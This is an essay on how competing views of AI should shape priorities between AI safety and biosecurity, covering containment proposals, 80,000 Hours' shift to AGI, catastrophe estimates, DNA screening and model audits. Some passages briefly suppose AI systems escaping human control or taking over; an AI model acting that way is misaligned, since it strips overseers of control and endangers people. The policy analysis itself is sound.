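Governments and donors have to set priorities without knowing which view is right. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to make new technology safer. Someone who holds the wave view would probably divide it between AI and biotechnology. Someone who holds the normal-technology view would put much of it into hospitals, software security and other defences that work whatever causes the harm. Someone who holds the dominant-driver view would spend most of it on AI, even if the foundation's main concern was pandemics.

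### Containing AI and biology together

*The Coming Wave* ends with ten steps towards containment. They run from technical safety, audits and choke points to international alliances and public movements. Suleyman and Bhaskar took some of their inspiration from the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose plan for biosecurity is to delay, detect and defend against engineered pathogens. At least four of the ten steps cover biology as well as AI:

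- *Technical safety.* They call for "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety".
- *Audits.* In notes on the book, Gervet lists the screening of all synthesised DNA under this step, next to identity checks on people who use AI models.
- *Businesses.* Companies in AI and synthetic biology would adopt new structures that balance profit with safety.
- *Government.* Developers of AI and other advanced technologies would need licences, with stricter conditions for more capable systems.

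The step on choke points mostly concerns AI. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them and ASML supplies the machines that TSMC needs, so governments could slow AI by restricting what these companies sell. Those restrictions would not stop someone from using a DNA synthesiser at home.

In *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the proposals naive. They recall the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty, and think AI safety is more like the second. This criticism applies better to the AI half of the programme than to the biological half, since checking DNA orders and keeping germs inside a laboratory are closer to engineering problems.

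Suleyman's *Containment for AI* (2024) applies the idea almost entirely to AI. He still wants licences, audits and treaties, but he mentions engineered pathogens only in passing, as something that does belong in a sealed box. A government that followed the article would probably spend much less on biosafety than one that followed the book.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, and they sort their proposals into four groups. The proposals in three of the groups, such as protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, and building early-warning systems, should help whatever happens with AI. The fourth group includes encouraging *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that this group could make a superintelligent AI harder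 to control.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and if most applications relied on a few models, a single flaw could affect all of them. Similarly, computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies to Thompson, who agrees that AI's economic effects will be slow but thinks its dangers may justify drastic government action. The paper calls an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of those who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. It argues that restrictions on the best models would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models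 are only months behind.

They also concede that slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers, so their case for safety depends on whether AI helps defenders more. Their best examples come from cybersecurity, where a company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers in a day. Vaccinating millions of people takes much longer, so a few months' delay could help more in biology than they acknowledge.

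Those who see AI as one technology wave among several expect its benefits to arrive slowly, so they also want governments to help AI spread by training workers, publishing government data and making electricity grids more reliable. One precedent is an American law of 2000 that made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online business.

### Putting AI first

80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, and would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It argued that AGI might plausibly arrive within a decade, that people could still influence it before laws and norms were in place, and that the organisation didn't have enough staff to cover AI properly and everything else too.

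It kept its older articles online and still covers biosecurity where AI adds to the danger, but someone who wanted to prevent natural pandemics could expect much less new advice. The same reasoning applies to energy. If AI is going to design far better batteries in ten years, an engineer who cares about clean power might achieve more by helping AI go well than by working on batteries. But if AI can't do this by then, the world will have lost ten years of that engineer's work on batteries.

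80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* explains that the organization looks for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. This method first led it to global poverty, then to factory farming and engineered pandemics, and AI has been at the top of its list since 2016. 80,000 Hours worries most that humans will lose control of AI systems or that dictators will use them to gain power. It estimates that only about 1,000 people work on keeping AI under control.

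Preventing engineered pandemics is also a strong priority by the same tests. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd estimates that the world probably spends less than $10 billion on preventing the worst pandemics, compared with about $1.6 trillion on climate projects, and he thinks the problem is unusually solvable. Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, is an example of how people who put AI first can also see a strong case for biosecurity.

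80,000 Hours' shift in focus to AI drew several objections on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter, untanglerfish, asked the organisation to promise to return to a broad focus if, for example, AI models failed to reach a chosen benchmark by 2030. A post, *80 000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, accepts that the decision may be justified but complains that readers had little say in it. Others worried that the organisation would lose credibility if AI progress levelled off.

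The request for a promise looks more reasonable now than when it was made. The 80,000 Hours announcement originally called AGI plausible "by 2030". In early 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade", and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Revising a forecast is sensible, but without a published threshold, an organisation could keep moving the date and never reconsider its strategy.

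80,000 Hours acknowledges that its move is a bet and leaves other problems more neglected. It suggests that someone else could start an organisation for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security.

### Estimates of the two risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated about a 1 in 10 chance that AI that doesn't share human aims would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and about a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would. By existential catastrophe he meant human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. These were his personal judgements, made before ChatGPT and most of the COVID-19 pandemic.

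Later estimates are lower but also rank AI as the greatest risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would. Forecasters with excellent records gave 0.38% and 0.01%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than the one Ord estimated, which explains part of the difference.

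Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers shouldn't rely on such figures. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable grounds for estimating the risk from AI. The disagreement among forecasters supports their view, since Ord's figure for pandemics is more than 300 times the lowest. The forecasters' ranking of the risks may still be more reliable than their numbers, although they had read many of the same arguments, so they may not have reached it independently.

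The risks from AI and engineered pandemics overlap. If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, one researcher might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics. Suppose that in 100 futures, 10 end with AI taking control and 3 with an engineered pandemic, and that 2 of the pandemics required AI. Perfect AI safety would prevent 12 catastrophes and perfect biosecurity would prevent 3. That adds up to 15, although only 13 occur, because either one would prevent the 2 pandemics that required AI.

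A 2025 study by the same institute estimated this overlap. The median biosecurity expert in the study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% if governments also required DNA screening and AI companies protected their models. These figures are again only judgements, but they suggest that people could reduce a risk created partly by AI without changing AI itself very much.

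### Which technology should come first?

Bostrom would prefer superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, and his reasoning can also apply to biotechnology. In *Superintelligence*, he distinguishes a *state risk*, which grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, from a *step risk*, which comes from making a transition. Living with cheap tools for making pathogens is mainly a state risk, because each year brings another chance of disaster. Creating superintelligence is mainly a step risk. If people survive that step, a superintelligence might develop vaccines or detect new diseases fast enough to end the danger from pathogens.

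The order matters only if one technology changes the risk from the other, or if waiting makes a technology safer. The table uses figures close to Ord's and treats the two risks as independent.

| What happens | Risk from AI | Risk from pandemics | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives late and neither risk changes | 10% | 3% | 12.7% |
| AI arrives early and ends the risk of pandemics | 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
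| AI arrives late and the extra time makes it safer | 7% | 3% | 9.8% |
| AI arrives early and doubles the risk of pandemics | 10% | 6% | 15.4% |

Early AI helps only if it reduces the danger from biology by more than a delay would have reduced the danger from AI. Bostrom saw this difficulty too, and favoured speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

AI capabilities also arrive in stages. A model that helps an amateur make a virus is likely to come years before one that can protect everyone from viruses. Even if Bostrom is right about superintelligence, the years before it arrives could be more dangerous than if AI had developed slowly. Early biosecurity is therefore more important, whichever order of development someone prefers.

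### The cost of choosing wrongly

If AI drives other technologies but governments treat it as one wave among several, they may spend too little on AI safety until it is too late. They may neglect to prepare for the next pandemic if they focus only on AI and it turns out to be just one of several waves.

Suppose 100 specialists can work on either AI or biosecurity. The value of each group's work grows with the square root of its size, because the first few people do the most useful jobs. If AI is dominant, a given number of people achieve three times as much by working on AI as on biosecurity. If AI is one wave among several, they achieve the same amount in either field.

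| People in AI / biosecurity | Total value if AI is dominant | Total value if AI is one wave |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| 90 / 10 | 31.6 | 12.6 |
| 100 / 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |

An even split gives up about a tenth of the possible value if AI is dominant. Sending everyone to AI gives up 29% if AI is one wave among several, and it isn't the best choice even if AI is dominant. If AI work were ten times as valuable instead of three times, the even split would give up about 23%. The argument for a strong focus on AI therefore depends on how much more valuable that work is. But the table describes everyone in the two fields together, so a single organisation can reasonably specialise if others cover the other field.

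The calculation also leaves out irreversible mistakes, which could include losing control of AI or an engineered pandemic. Releasing a model is harder to reverse than restricting one. The American government once restricted encryption software, and courts and officials later removed most of the limits. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course, but promoting open models is the part of their programme that would be hardest to reverse.

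### Measures that suit all three views

People who expect very different things from AI support screening of synthetic DNA orders. A company that receives an order compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman all signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Kapoor and Narayanan also want better screening.

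The need for screening has grown as synthetic DNA has become cheaper. According to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, it cost $300,000 to make the poliovirus genome in 2002, while the materials would now cost less than $1,000. Screening can't stop natural outbreaks, and a buyer may evade it by splitting an order between companies or finding one that doesn't screen.

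Many American companies screen DNA orders voluntarily. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's screening framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that a new policy covers federally funded science, but that only Congress can close the gap for other buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed a bill, and two members of the House have proposed a narrower one.

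Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the federal standard for DNA screening was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026. Companies would then have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. This matters because AI may be able to design a harmful protein with an unfamiliar sequence. On 2 October the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance.

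American rules also can't cover every supplier, since about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks foreign companies might adopt American requirements to keep selling to American customers, which could work faster than a treaty.

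Independent measurement of AI's abilities would also help on any of the three views. It could show whether reliability is catching up with test scores, and let outsiders check companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their research. Audits are one of Suleyman's ten steps. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Trump and Biden White Houses on AI, have jointly called for compulsory safety audits of the most advanced models.

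Harvard's Belfer Center finds that the United States has no comprehensive federal system that requires outside audits or a review before release, so a lot depends on what companies choose to do. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, and it allows the EU's AI Office to run its own evaluations.
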